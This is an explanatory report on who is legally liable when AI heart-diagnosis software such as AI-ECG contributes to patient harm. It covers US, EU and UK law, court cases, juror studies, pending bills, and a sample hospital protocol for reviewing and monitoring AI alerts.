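A claim can fail for lack of proof of causation even when the doctor was plainly careless. In many courts, the family must show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the death. Suppose 20 of every 100 people with a weak heart die within a given time if untreated, and 12 die if treated. Treatment would have saved eight of the 20, or 40%, so a family suing over any of the 20 deaths would lose. If treatment cut the deaths to eight, it would have saved 12 of the 20, or 60%, and the family could win. Some US states compensate patients for losing a smaller chance of survival.

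A hospital can be liable even if it did nothing wrong itself, because an employer is responsible for its employees' negligence. But many US doctors are not hospital employees, which gives the hospital an argument against paying. A patient's family can avoid this problem by claiming that the hospital itself was careless. Mello and Guha cite a case against St Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta, which had allegedly failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. In a similar claim about an AI tool, the family would need to learn whether the hospital had checked the tool's error rate on its own patients, and the hospital holds those records.

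In a product liability claim, the patient does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but must first persuade the court that software is a product. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), many courts have limited this kind of claim to tangible goods such as cars and drugs. In some newer decisions, courts have treated software as a product if the developer designed it, sold it widely and controlled the feature that caused the harm.

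The patient must then identify the defect. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, in and outside healthcare. Patients struggled when they could show only that the software had given a wrong answer, and not how or why. Most states also expect them to describe a safer design that the company could reasonably have used. A defect is harder to identify in a neural network than in a car brake, because no single part of the network makes it misread a particular ECG.

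Software can give a wrong answer without being defective. False positives are a published limitation of Anumana's software. The family would have to show that the software performed worse than it should have, or that the warnings were inadequate. That usually takes data on many patients.

Federal law blocks some state-law claims over medical devices that the FDA has reviewed. The Supreme Court has applied this rule to devices with full premarket approval, but generally not to those that the FDA cleared because they resembled an existing device. The FDA cleared Anumana's software this way, so the rule would probably not block a claim about it.

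### One AI-ECG alert, four versions of events

Suppose AI-ECG software flags the 70-year-old woman's tracing for a low ejection fraction, and she dies four months later. Under general legal principles, her family's best claim depends on what happened after the flag, though a real case would also depend on local law.

A doctor might accept an AI tool's false flag for heart failure as the explanation for a patient's breathlessness, prescribe drugs without ordering an echocardiogram, and miss the blood clot in her lung that kills her. Her family would have a strong claim against the doctor, because US regulators treat this kind of software as a reason for further testing, not as a diagnosis, and an echocardiogram would probably have exposed the error. The maker has told users to expect false alarms, so the claim against it would be weak unless it knew of a particular problem in patients like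 her and didn't disclose it.

The doctor might instead have overridden a correct flag, taking it for another false alarm when the patient's ejection fraction was 25%. Some scepticism would have been reasonable, because about seven in ten flags in Anumana's study were false. However, she was breathless, which made the flag more likely to be right, and an echo is a safe test. The doctor would be in a better position with a specific reason on record, such as a normal echo the month before, than with a note that the software is often wrong. The family would still have to prove that treatment would probably have saved her. They would have little basis for a claim against the maker, because its software gave the right answer.

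If the doctor never saw the alert, the hospital is the more natural target for a claim, because it decided where alerts would go and who would read them. The doctor would be at fault only if a reasonable doctor would have checked the place where the alert was sent. If the software failed to deliver the alert, as when a Philips service did not pass recordings to its technicians, the family could bring a claim against the company instead.

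A case against the software company Cerner gives some idea of how that claim might go. Crowell & Moring's *Unhappy Consumers Will Drive the Next Wave of AI Lawsuits* describes a patient who suffered brain damage after staff started checking his blood oxygen too late. He blamed the way the ordering software set the start time. After settling with the hospital and the doctor, he sued Cerner for careless design and failing to warn users. The trial court ruled for Cerner, partly because he had not identified any industry standard that the company had to meet. An appeals court revived the claim, and Mello and Guha list it among the cases in which a court accepted an argument about a defective user interface. The patient could describe what was wrong with the screen. The woman's family might find it just as easy to explain that an alert went to the wrong inbox, which is simpler than explaining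 a neural network's error.

In the last version, the doctor saw the alert and requested an urgent echo, but the woman died on the waiting list. The doctor would probably not be liable if they had done what they could, such as ordering a blood test for heart failure, telling her which symptoms were an emergency and chasing the appointment. A doctor who added her to the list and forgot about her would be more likely to be liable.

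Her family could argue that the hospital should have arranged enough echoes before switching the software on, but courts are often reluctant to tell hospitals, especially public ones, how to spend limited money. The hospital could also argue that she was no worse off, because without the AI nobody would have suspected a weak heart. That argument would be less convincing if the AI's false alarms had lengthened her wait.

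### What US courts have decided

The closest heart case, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, is about a screening program that followed fixed rules. The Alabama Supreme Court decided it in May 2023, and Justia reproduces the opinion.

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a family medicine clinic in 2015. His father had died of an inherited heart defect, and he wanted to know whether he had it too. The clinic used a screening programme of up to 31 tests from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff measured his heart by ultrasound and sent the measurements, but apparently not the images, to HeartWise in Texas. The company's software classed the ultrasound result as normal. A clinic doctor read his ECG and also called it normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner then told him he had a clean bill of health.

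He died 17 days later. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle that can cause a fatal heart rhythm. One of the clinic's doctors testified that no one had interpreted the ultrasound film before the patient died.

The court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise. Under the licence, the clinic kept the final say over patient care, so diagnosis was the clinic's job. The family had not alleged that HeartWise entered the numbers wrongly or that its rules for what counted as "normal" were inaccurate. Their own cardiology expert blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a programme meant for people in their 50s.

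Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites the case to show that contracts can protect developers. The licence helped HeartWise, but so did the missing evidence. The court accepted that the company was responsible for entering data correctly and for having accurate rules. A family who could prove that the software itself was wrong might have done better.

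The court also revived the negligence claim against the clinic and its doctors because they had never asked the trial court to dismiss it, not because the court had found them careless. (Mello and Guha's summary gives a different reason.) It revived a fraud claim against HeartWise as well, over promotional material that described the screening as comprehensive. A company whose contract leaves diagnosis to the doctor can therefore still face a fraud claim if its advertising promises more.

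Holland & Knight (2018) describe an earlier case, *Skounakis v. Sotillo*, which concerned who can give evidence about software. A patient died after taking drugs recommended by another doctor's program. A cardiologist was ready to testify that two of the drugs, phendimetrazine and liothyronine, were dangerous together. The New Jersey trial court excluded this testimony because the cardiologist was not a software expert, but an appeals court reversed that decision in March 2018.

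The ruling helps families when any competent doctor can see that the output was dangerous. It would help less with AI-ECG, because a cardiologist could testify that a breathless patient needed an echocardiogram but not explain why the software missed her weak heart.

Mello and Guha found that courts do not seem to distinguish AI from ordinary software, so rulings on older software could shape later AI cases. Newer lawsuits may change the law more. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal trial court allowed product liability claims over alleged design defects in a chatbot, such as missing age checks, but dismissed those based on what the chatbot had said. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes *Winters v. OpenAI*, a California lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT's health guidance contributed to a near-fatal emergency. The Congressional Research Service noted in August 2026 that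 lawsuits over health-related AI were generally at an early stage, with no findings yet on who was right.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

Because there are so few verdicts, researchers have asked members of the public to judge imaginary cases. The best-known recent experiment, by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. It was about radiology, not heart care.

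The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. Doctors wanted to give t-PA, a drug that can make bleeding worse, so they ordered a CT scan to rule out a bleed in the brain. AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient received the drug, and the bleeding caused permanent brain damage.

Half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had looked at it before seeing the result and again afterwards. The conclusion was wrong in both versions. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient after a single reading, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) after a double one. The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a plausible range from 11 to 33. (One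 paragraph of the AJMC article states the result the wrong way round.)

In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, participants judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, not whether a correct reading would have prevented the injury. They answered online, without hearing from expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. The percentages are therefore not a forecast of verdicts, but the gap between them suggests that people care about how a doctor reached a wrong answer.

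AJMC reports that the 52.9% was close to the figure in scenarios without AI, so the double reading may only have cancelled out the extra blame that came with the AI. The same team had compared cases with and without AI in an earlier experiment, which had 1,334 US adults according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025). Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes five versions of each case, which varied in whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rate. Participants blamed the radiologist more when the AI had found what the radiologist missed, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. They blamed the radiologist less when they knew the AI's error rate.

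If a doctor overrides a correct AI-ECG flag and the patient's family sues, the doctor would want the jury to hear that most flags of this kind are false, while the family's lawyer would want it to hear that the software was right about this patient.

The double-reading result may apply to echoes, because a cardiologist can look again at a valve or a contour. If a cardiologist first read the echo without the AI and then missed severe aortic stenosis despite a correct flag, a jury might be kinder. The result does not apply to an AI-ECG flag for a weak heart (low ejection fraction), because nobody can see that on the tracing, so reading it twice shows little extra care. Ordering an echo, or recording a good reason not to, would be a closer equivalent to double reading.

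Reading twice also takes time, as Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), which leaves each practice to weigh that time against the legal risk. Based on the times in the Kaiser Permanente trial, a cardiologist who reported 30 echoes a day unaided and then finalised an AI draft of each would spend up to 2.3 hours a day more than without AI. Finalising the AI drafts without the unaided read would save almost two hours. The second look would probably be quicker than the trial times used here, but much of the saving would still be lost.

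It is unclear whether patients would benefit from double reading, in which clinicians give their own answer before seeing the AI's. ECG readers in Siena worked in this order, and they often kept a wrong diagnosis even after seeing the AI's correct one. A hospital that adopted double reading could therefore look more careful to a jury and still miss the same disease.

Fear of blame may also lead doctors to follow the AI when they should not. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird expects more unnecessary scans and follow-up as a result. In heart care, doctors could end up ordering an echo for nearly every patient the AI flags, rather than ordering selectively as they did in the EAGLE trial.

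### US state laws and bills

California's *AB 316*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives misdiagnosis as an example of harm the law could cover.

The woman's family would gain little from the law. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* points out that other defences remain. A hospital could still argue that it took reasonable care, or that she would have died anyway. In a letter published by the University of San Diego (2025), supporters said the law clarified what the law should already be.

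Another Californian bill, AB 2575, would limit a defence that companies and hospitals sometimes use, that a clinician's mistake was a new cause of the harm and ended their own responsibility. According to the text in LegiScan's *CA AB2575*, those who develop, modify, select or deploy clinical decision software could no longer base this defence on a clinician's failure to override the software. If the woman's doctor had followed a wrong flag, both the doctor and the software's maker could then have to pay. The bill had not become law by 28 August 2026, when the state Senate agreed to reconsider it, according to LegiScan.

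Other states have discussed the question but not settled it. In *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), Manatt Health counted about 20 state bills introduced in 2026 on liability for AI, none of which had passed by the middle of the year. The bills would change liability in different ways. One would extend malpractice law to doctors who rely too heavily on AI, which would add to the pressure on clinicians.

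One proposal in Congress, the AI LEAD Act from Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems, including those in healthcare, as products, according to Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *Durbin, Hawley Join to Introduce Products Liability Cause of Action Bill*. That would settle whether the software is a product, but the patient would still have to show that it was defective.

A separate discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* warns that a hospital that "substantially" modified a tool could count as a developer. Retraining an algorithm on local ECGs might well qualify. It is less clear whether raising the alert threshold would, and hospitals that thought it did might avoid useful local adjustments.

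### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces rules from 1985 that did not settle whether software on its own was a product. The new directive expressly covers software and AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, although a substantial update can make one count as new.

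An injured patient must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement relevant to the harm, such as one in the EU's AI Act.

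Another presumption, the most important for AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The patient then need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the company has to rebut the presumption. A patient who cannot explain how a neural network went wrong could therefore still win in Europe, but may lose for that reason alone in the US.

Keeping a human in the loop would also protect the company less. If a defect and someone else's mistake both contribute to an injury, the other person's mistake does not reduce what the company owes the patient. The company can ask the hospital for a contribution afterwards if national law allows. A company also cannot use a licence like HeartWise's to exclude its liability to the patient.

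These rules would make little difference in three of the four versions of the woman's case. If her doctor overrode a correct flag, or no echo was available, the software had worked correctly. If the hospital had sent the alert to an inbox that nobody read, the hospital was at fault. The directive would help most if the output was wrong, and even then the maker could argue that a false alarm within the published error rate is not a defect. Makers can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the problem.

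Each country's own law still governs claims against doctors and hospitals. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European patient may therefore find it easier to prove a case against the AI's maker than against the hospital, whereas the reverse is usually true in the United States.

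### The United Kingdom

The new directive does not apply in Great Britain, though British companies that sell in the EU will be subject to it. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 still governs product claims in Great Britain, and it defines a product as goods or electricity. The Act probably covers software built into an ECG machine, but it is uncertain whether it covers software that a hospital downloads or uses online. The Law Commission of England and Wales began a review of product liability in 2025, partly because of such questions.

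A patient harmed in an NHS hospital would usually sue the hospital trust for negligence. The trust is legally responsible for its employees' negligence, and a state scheme pays the compensation, so doctors rarely pay it themselves. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, can still investigate them.

English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way, and whether that practice is logically defensible. As long as doctors disagree about how to respond to AI-ECG flags, a doctor who overrides one for a sensible reason has a good defence. That defence will weaken if ordering an echo becomes the routine response to a flag. English law is also strict about causation. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a case about a delayed cancer diagnosis, the House of Lords refused to compensate a patient for losing a less-than-even chance of a cure.

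British and Irish courts had little experience of AI claims in 2020, when *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* was published. The paper described courts as reluctant to hold developers liable, which left the clinician with the final decision and liability for it.

### Should clinicians answer for outputs they cannot inspect?

Patel, Chetarajupalli and colleagues (2025), in *A narrative review on ethical considerations and challenges in AI-driven cardiology*, argue that clinicians must keep ultimate responsibility and evaluate AI recommendations critically before acting on them. One practical reason is that the doctor knows the patient's symptoms and can order another test. A family can also identify the doctor easily, and can show that a breathless patient should have had an echocardiogram without having to understand an algorithm. If doctors knew that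 the AI company would pay for every mistake, some might check less.

The argument for holding clinicians liable is strongest when they can check the output, such as an outline of the heart on an echocardiogram. Holding a family doctor responsible for a hidden error in an AI-ECG result will not make the software more accurate. The company that makes the software chose the training data and the alert threshold, and it profits from sales.

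*Ethical Challenges and Current Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology* (Chamsi-Pasha and Chamsi-Pasha, 2025) describes a scientific statement from the American Heart Association that would treat an algorithm more like a drug. The FDA would approve it, the developer would investigate failures, and a doctor would be responsible only for using it as labelled. A doctor who treated a flag from the algorithm as a diagnosis would still be liable, but one who followed the instructions would not be liable for a hidden error. According to the paper, it remains unclear whether the law will take this approach.

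The argument that clinicians should carry the responsibility is weakest when the software gives a negative result. A doctor should still investigate a patient with worrying symptoms, whatever the software reports. But if the patient feels well and the result is negative, the doctor has nothing to act on. Only the maker, or a hospital that follows up a sample of negative results, could discover that the software was missing too many cases.

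Clinicians are divided over who should be liable. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm from AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the juror experiments, told AJMC (2026) that software companies currently have little legal exposure and that practitioners are left to take the blame.

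The case for making the company pay is stronger when the software works without a clinician. The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, has said that it accepts liability for the test's performance. A company that did the same for heart software would have a financial reason to track errors after the sale, but it would probably charge more to cover the risk.

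A more radical proposal would license AI as a type of healthcare provider. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a US policy group, would require these providers to carry the equivalent of malpractice insurance. Patients would then have someone to claim against, even if the developer was a small company with few assets. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced bills based on the model in 2026, but Manatt Health expected neither to advance that year.

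ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* treats autonomous clinical AI as a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device". A state cannot remove the FDA's authority by relabelling a device, but calling AI a service could make it harder for patients to bring product liability claims, because courts have often refused to apply product law to services. A patient might then have to prove that the AI fell below a professional standard, and nobody has decided what that standard should be.

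The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *H 8052* (2026) would let a developer escape liability by showing that its model met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. That might work for software that measures a ventricle, since sonographers do the same job. It is harder to apply to AI-ECG, because no human can reliably find a weak heart on an ECG. If a court compared the software with an unaided doctor, the developer could escape liability even if the software missed many patients. But if the court used an echo as the standard, the developer would fail to meet it whenever the software missed a patient.

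## How can responsibility be assigned before an AI tool is used?

Before switching on an AI tool, a hospital can name a person for each job, from choosing the tool to shutting it down, and set a deadline for dealing with each alert. EU law will require parts of this for much heart AI from August 2028. US device law mainly regulates the companies that make the software, so American hospitals must organise most of the checking themselves.

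### The EU AI Act

The AI Act gives different duties to "providers", usually the companies that make an AI system, and "deployers", the organisations and professionals that use it. Its most demanding rules cover "high-risk" systems. As Allgårdh and colleagues explain, AI-ECG software is high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before it can be sold.

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules in July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) and the European Parliament's summary, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The later date applies to AI-ECG and echo software. Team-NB, the association of the bodies that assess medical devices, confirms that the Act's requirements still apply directly to these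 devices.

A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 August 2030 as the final compliance date for systems intended for public authorities, which could include some public hospitals. In 2029, a hospital could therefore still be using AI-ECG software that the high-risk rules do not cover.

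Every hospital that uses AI must already take measures to support "AI literacy" among its staff, though it need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Until July 2026, the duty was stricter, and hospitals had to do their best to ensure that staff had enough AI literacy. Lawmakers relaxed it to reduce the burden on smaller organisations in particular, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A short general course might satisfy the current duty, despite the limits of such courses described earlier.

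The 2028 rules, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), are more specific. Under Article 14, makers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Makers must also help these people stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, a hospital must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them.

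Authority is easy to overlook when assigning responsibility. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. A nurse who reviews AI-ECG alerts but cannot order an echo, reach a doctor or report a fault would be in that position.

Hospitals must also monitor the system as the maker's instructions describe. If they have reason to think it endangers patients, they must stop using it and tell the maker or distributor and the authorities. They must keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. That is short for finding a hidden fault, since six months of logs would have covered only the last quarter of the two-year fault in the Philips monitoring service.

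For the stand-alone group of high-risk systems, the Act also requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights and to tell people that they are subject to such a system. These two duties would not normally apply to AI-ECG, so whether patients are told about the software would depend on the hospital's own policy or national law.

The rules could change again before 2028. By 2 August 2027 (2028 according to Orrick), the Commission must specify which requirements it will relax where product safety law already gives equal protection. It can relax makers' duties but not hospitals' duties under Article 26. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would exempt AI medical devices from all the high-risk requirements. If lawmakers adopted it, Article 26 would no longer apply to AI-ECG.

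### US rules for makers and hospitals

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, depending partly on whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The exemption does not cover software that analyses a medical image or a signal such as an ECG. When the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026, it gave some simpler tools more leeway but kept this limit, so AI-ECG and echo software remain medical devices. A program that only suggests guideline drugs for a patient with a known low ejection fraction might be exempt, and the hospital might then be the only body that checks it.

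A company normally needs a new FDA authorisation for a change to an authorised AI device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. But it can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what effects they could have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, so a hospital may receive a new version that the FDA has not reviewed separately. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

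If a device may have contributed to a patient's death, US hospitals must report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. If it may have contributed to a serious injury, they must report the injury to the manufacturer. Doctors' offices are exempt. FDA rules do not require a hospital to test AI-ECG software on its own patients or to name someone to read the alerts.

| | European Union | United States |
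|---|---|---|
| Maker | From August 2028: build in oversight and logs, state the system's accuracy and known risks, correct or withdraw faulty products | Now: obtain FDA authorisation, follow any agreed plan for updates, report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions |
| Hospital | Now: support staff AI literacy. From August 2028: assign oversight, monitor, keep logs, suspend use and report when there is a risk | Now: report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device |
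| Clinician | Few separate duties under the Act for an employee, but a self-employed doctor counts as a deployer | Professional standards and negligence law |

### Professional guidance and local testing

Professional bodies ask more of hospitals than US device law does. The American Heart Association (2025) urged health systems to adopt clear, simple rules for AI, partly because FDA review covers only a small share of the tools in use or development. Its science advisory is *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (Jain, Goto and colleagues, 2025).

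The advisory recommends evaluating AI tools before they go live, during their introduction and once they are in regular use, with more rigour for riskier tools. According to the association's summary, *Top Things to Know* (St. Laurent, 2025), existing frameworks are often too burdensome for hospitals with few resources. Sorting tools by risk would help these hospitals use their limited staff well. An AI estimate of ejection fraction from an echo might need less monitoring than an AI-ECG flag because a cardiologist can check the estimate by eye.

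The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It recommends a formal governance structure, checks for risk and bias, continued monitoring, staff training and confidential reporting of safety events. Like the heart association's summary, it leaves each hospital to decide who does what.

The European Commission's Safe Hearts Plan for cardiovascular health, launched in December 2025, gives AI a prominent role. In *Artificial intelligence in the EU Safe Hearts Plan*, van Kolfschooten, Hattab and colleagues (2026) argue that the plan offers little guidance on introducing AI, and that the division of responsibility between developers, manufacturers, hospitals and other users remains unclear. They cite a World Health Organization report in which 86% of responding European states named legal uncertainty as a barrier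 to AI, while only 8% had liability rules specific to AI in health. They want governments to assign responsibility explicitly. In the meantime, a hospital and a supplier can settle some practical matters in their contract, such as who counts the alerts and who announces an update.

Many hospitals have not tested their tools locally. MedTech Dive reports on a study of 2023 survey data in which about 65% of US hospitals used AI or other predictive models linked to the patient record, and 61% of those had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own data. So about a quarter of all the hospitals surveyed were using models without having evaluated their accuracy locally. These figures are self-reported and cover every kind of predictive model, including tools for billing and scheduling.

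In the survey's 2024 round, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% had evaluated all or most of them. About three-quarters reported that more than one body was accountable for evaluation. A committee can bring useful expertise, but when several groups share a job, each may assume another is doing it.

### A sample protocol for AI-ECG alerts

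The closest published model for assigning responsibility in advance is Ngwu's *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (2026), which uses AI-ECG alerts for a weak heart as its example. Ngwu proposes that a hospital should name a clinical owner, keep its own record of the software version, write down what happens after each alert, and give someone the power to stop the tool. The article is a single doctor's viewpoint and contains no new data. LITFL's *Trustworthy AI in Cardiology* adds that hospitals should check whether the existing service can absorb the extra referrals before they adopt a tool.

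The sample below is for the health system in the earlier illustrative example, which runs the software on 10,000 ECGs a year and receives 1,616 alerts, or about 31 a week. The 70-year-old woman is one of its patients.

| Job | Owner | Deputy | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Head of cardiology | Deputy head of cardiology | Defines which patients the tool is for and confirms that the clinics can handle the extra tests |
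| Local testing | Hospital data scientist | Research cardiologist | Measures accuracy, failures and the number of alerts before launch and after each update |
| First review | Heart-results nurse | On-call cardiology doctor | Opens each alert and checks the patient's record |
| Follow-up | Clinician who ordered the ECG | Duty doctor at the same practice | Decides whether to order an echo and tells the patient |
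| Monitoring | Quality manager | Patient-safety manager | Counts cases every week and reviews accuracy every quarter |
| Shutdown | Medical director | Senior manager on call | Pauses the tool and tells everyone who receives its alerts |

The owners and deputies follow these rules:

1. An alert is a reason to consider an echo. No one diagnoses heart failure or starts treatment on the alert alone, and no one cancels a planned test because there was no alert.
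2. The nurse opens each alert within two working days and looks for urgent symptoms, known heart failure and a recent echo. If symptoms are urgent, the nurse phones the responsible clinician the same day. An unopened alert passes to the on-call cardiology doctor, who has one more working day.
3. The clinician who ordered the ECG makes a decision within ten working days of the alert. After that, the duty doctor has two working days. The head of cardiology personally closes any alert that is still open.
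4. A clinician who decides against an echo selects a reason: a recent echo, known disease, the patient's choice, a more important illness, or disagreement with the result. Disagreement needs a sentence of explanation. The record automatically stores the clinician's name, the date and the software version.
5. Every Monday, the quality manager compares the number of ECGs recorded with the number analysed, and the number of alerts sent with the number reviewed.
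6. Anyone who suspects a fault or an injury tells the patient-safety office the same day. The office saves the ECG, the output and the logs, then informs the maker and any regulator that the law requires it to tell.
7. The medical director pauses the tool if a fault may have seriously harmed a patient, if no one can explain a gap in the weekly count within one working day, if more than 10% of alerts are overdue two weeks running, or if accuracy falls below the agreed limit. Staff still finish the alerts they have already received. The medical director restarts the tool only after a written review.

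The head of cardiology chooses the tool but does not decide when to shut it down, because people can be slow to abandon something they chose. The hospital also switches off any prediction that it has no plan to act on. Allgårdh and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance how to handle unexpected findings and predictions of future disease, which AI-ECG can produce from a tracing that a doctor ordered for another reason.

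For local testing, the data scientist first runs the software on stored ECGs from patients who also had an echo. If 200 of these patients had a low ejection fraction, a sensitivity of 86% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The software then runs on new ECGs for a month without sending alerts, to show how many staff would receive. Ngwu recommends this kind of silent test before a wider launch.

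A weekly count might look like this:

| Count | Number | What happened to them |
|---|---:|---|
| ECGs recorded | 220 | 192 analysed, 26 rejected for poor quality, 2 with no result |
| Alerts produced | 31 | 31 reached the nurse's list |
| Alerts on the nurse's list | 31 | 24 have a decision, 7 are within the time limit |

The quality manager has to find out what happened to the two ECGs with no result. The first number must come from the ECG machines, because the AI software cannot count a recording it never received.

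The accuracy limit needs a longer period than a month. If half of the flagged patients have an echo, as in EAGLE, there would be about 202 echoes a quarter. At a positive predictive value of 16%, about 32 of them would show a low ejection fraction. The hospital could agree to pause the tool if 20 or fewer did. If the predictive value stayed at 16%, chance would trigger a pause in about one of every 100 quarters. If it halved, the rule would detect the fall in almost nine quarters out of ten. A monthly rule with a similarly low rate of false alarms would detect the same fall in only about one month in five.

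These figures do not cover patients the software missed. To find some of them, the quality manager could list everyone whose echo showed a low ejection fraction and check whether the software had flagged their latest ECG. The list would leave out patients who never had an echo, but it would require no extra tests.

### Automatic referral after two weeks

Some hospitals use systems that act when a clinician does not respond to an alert. In an expert discussion summarised by Decera Clinical, the cardiologist Sammy Elmariah described an alert for possible aortic stenosis based on a patient's echocardiogram. The clinician can accept or decline a referral with one click. If the clinician ignores the alert for two weeks, the system automatically refers the patient to the valve team.

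This protects patients whose alert goes to a doctor who is on leave, has changed jobs or never opens the message. The clinician can refuse the referral, and a valve specialist sees the patient before any treatment. But if the two weeks run out, no human approves the referral. The summary contains no figures on how many patients the system refers this way or how many benefit.

The added work depends on how many alerts clinicians ignore and how often those alerts are right. If a hospital sends 300 aortic stenosis alerts a year and clinicians ignore 30% of them, the valve team would receive 90 automatic referrals, or just under two a week. That may be manageable, and many of the referrals should be appropriate because an echo has already shown signs of the disease.

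The same rule would be much more wasteful for AI-ECG. If clinicians ignored 30% of the 1,616 alerts, the system would order about 485 echoes. About 77 would find a low ejection fraction and 408 would not. All 485 would take about 186 hours of staff time, at the 23 minutes per echo estimated earlier. Patients who urgently needed an echo for another reason might wait longer. The sample protocol therefore passes an ignored alert to another doctor instead of ordering the test.

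Automatic referral after two weeks could also lead busy clinicians to leave every alert to the system, because waiting takes even less effort than clicking "accept". Some patients would then wait for a referral they should have had immediately. Others might receive a letter about a valve specialist when they were dying of another disease or had already told their doctor they did not want a procedure.

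A hospital could test the rule by recording how often the valve team considers automatic referrals and clinician-accepted referrals useful. If the rates are similar, the system is probably finding patients whom clinicians overlooked. If automatic referrals are useful much less often, many clinicians probably had good reasons for not responding, and the hospital should ask for those reasons before referring anyone. It should also shorten the two-week period for patients with severe disease and symptoms such as fainting.

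### Staff shortages, updates and silent faults

Suppose the heart-results nurse leaves and the hospital takes two months to find a replacement. If each alert takes five minutes, which is a guess, the first review of 31 alerts a week takes about two and a half hours. The on-call cardiology doctor could do these reviews in a quiet week, but not in a week full of emergencies. Four overdue alerts would be more than 10% of the total, so use of the tool would stop after two such weeks in a row.

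The protocol would have prevented unread alerts from building up, but it would also delay some diagnoses, since the software correctly flags about 21 patients with a low ejection fraction in an average month. If the product allows it, the hospital could raise the alert threshold instead of pausing. In the earlier example, the highest threshold cut alerts from 1,616 to 695 a year but missed 48 more cases. The head of cardiology should decide in advance whether to accept more missed cases in return for fewer alerts, because nobody will have time to do so during a shortage. Deputies should come from different teams where possible, so that one flu outbreak does not remove both people.

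Updates are harder to manage because the hospital may not know about them. The contract should require the supplier to announce each new version, but the hospital can also check for itself. Every week, the data scientist could run the same 100 stored ECGs through the software, including some close to the alert threshold. If a result changes, the software or the way the hospital processes its ECGs has probably changed.

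The data scientist would then repeat the local test before the new version sends alerts. Even a small drop in specificity, from 86% to 83%, would add 291 false alerts a year and raise the total number of alerts by 18%. The nurse and the family doctors would notice the difference, though a supplier might reasonably describe the two versions as similar. If the supplier updates the software remotely and offers no way to delay the change, the hospital can only pause the alerts until it has finished testing.

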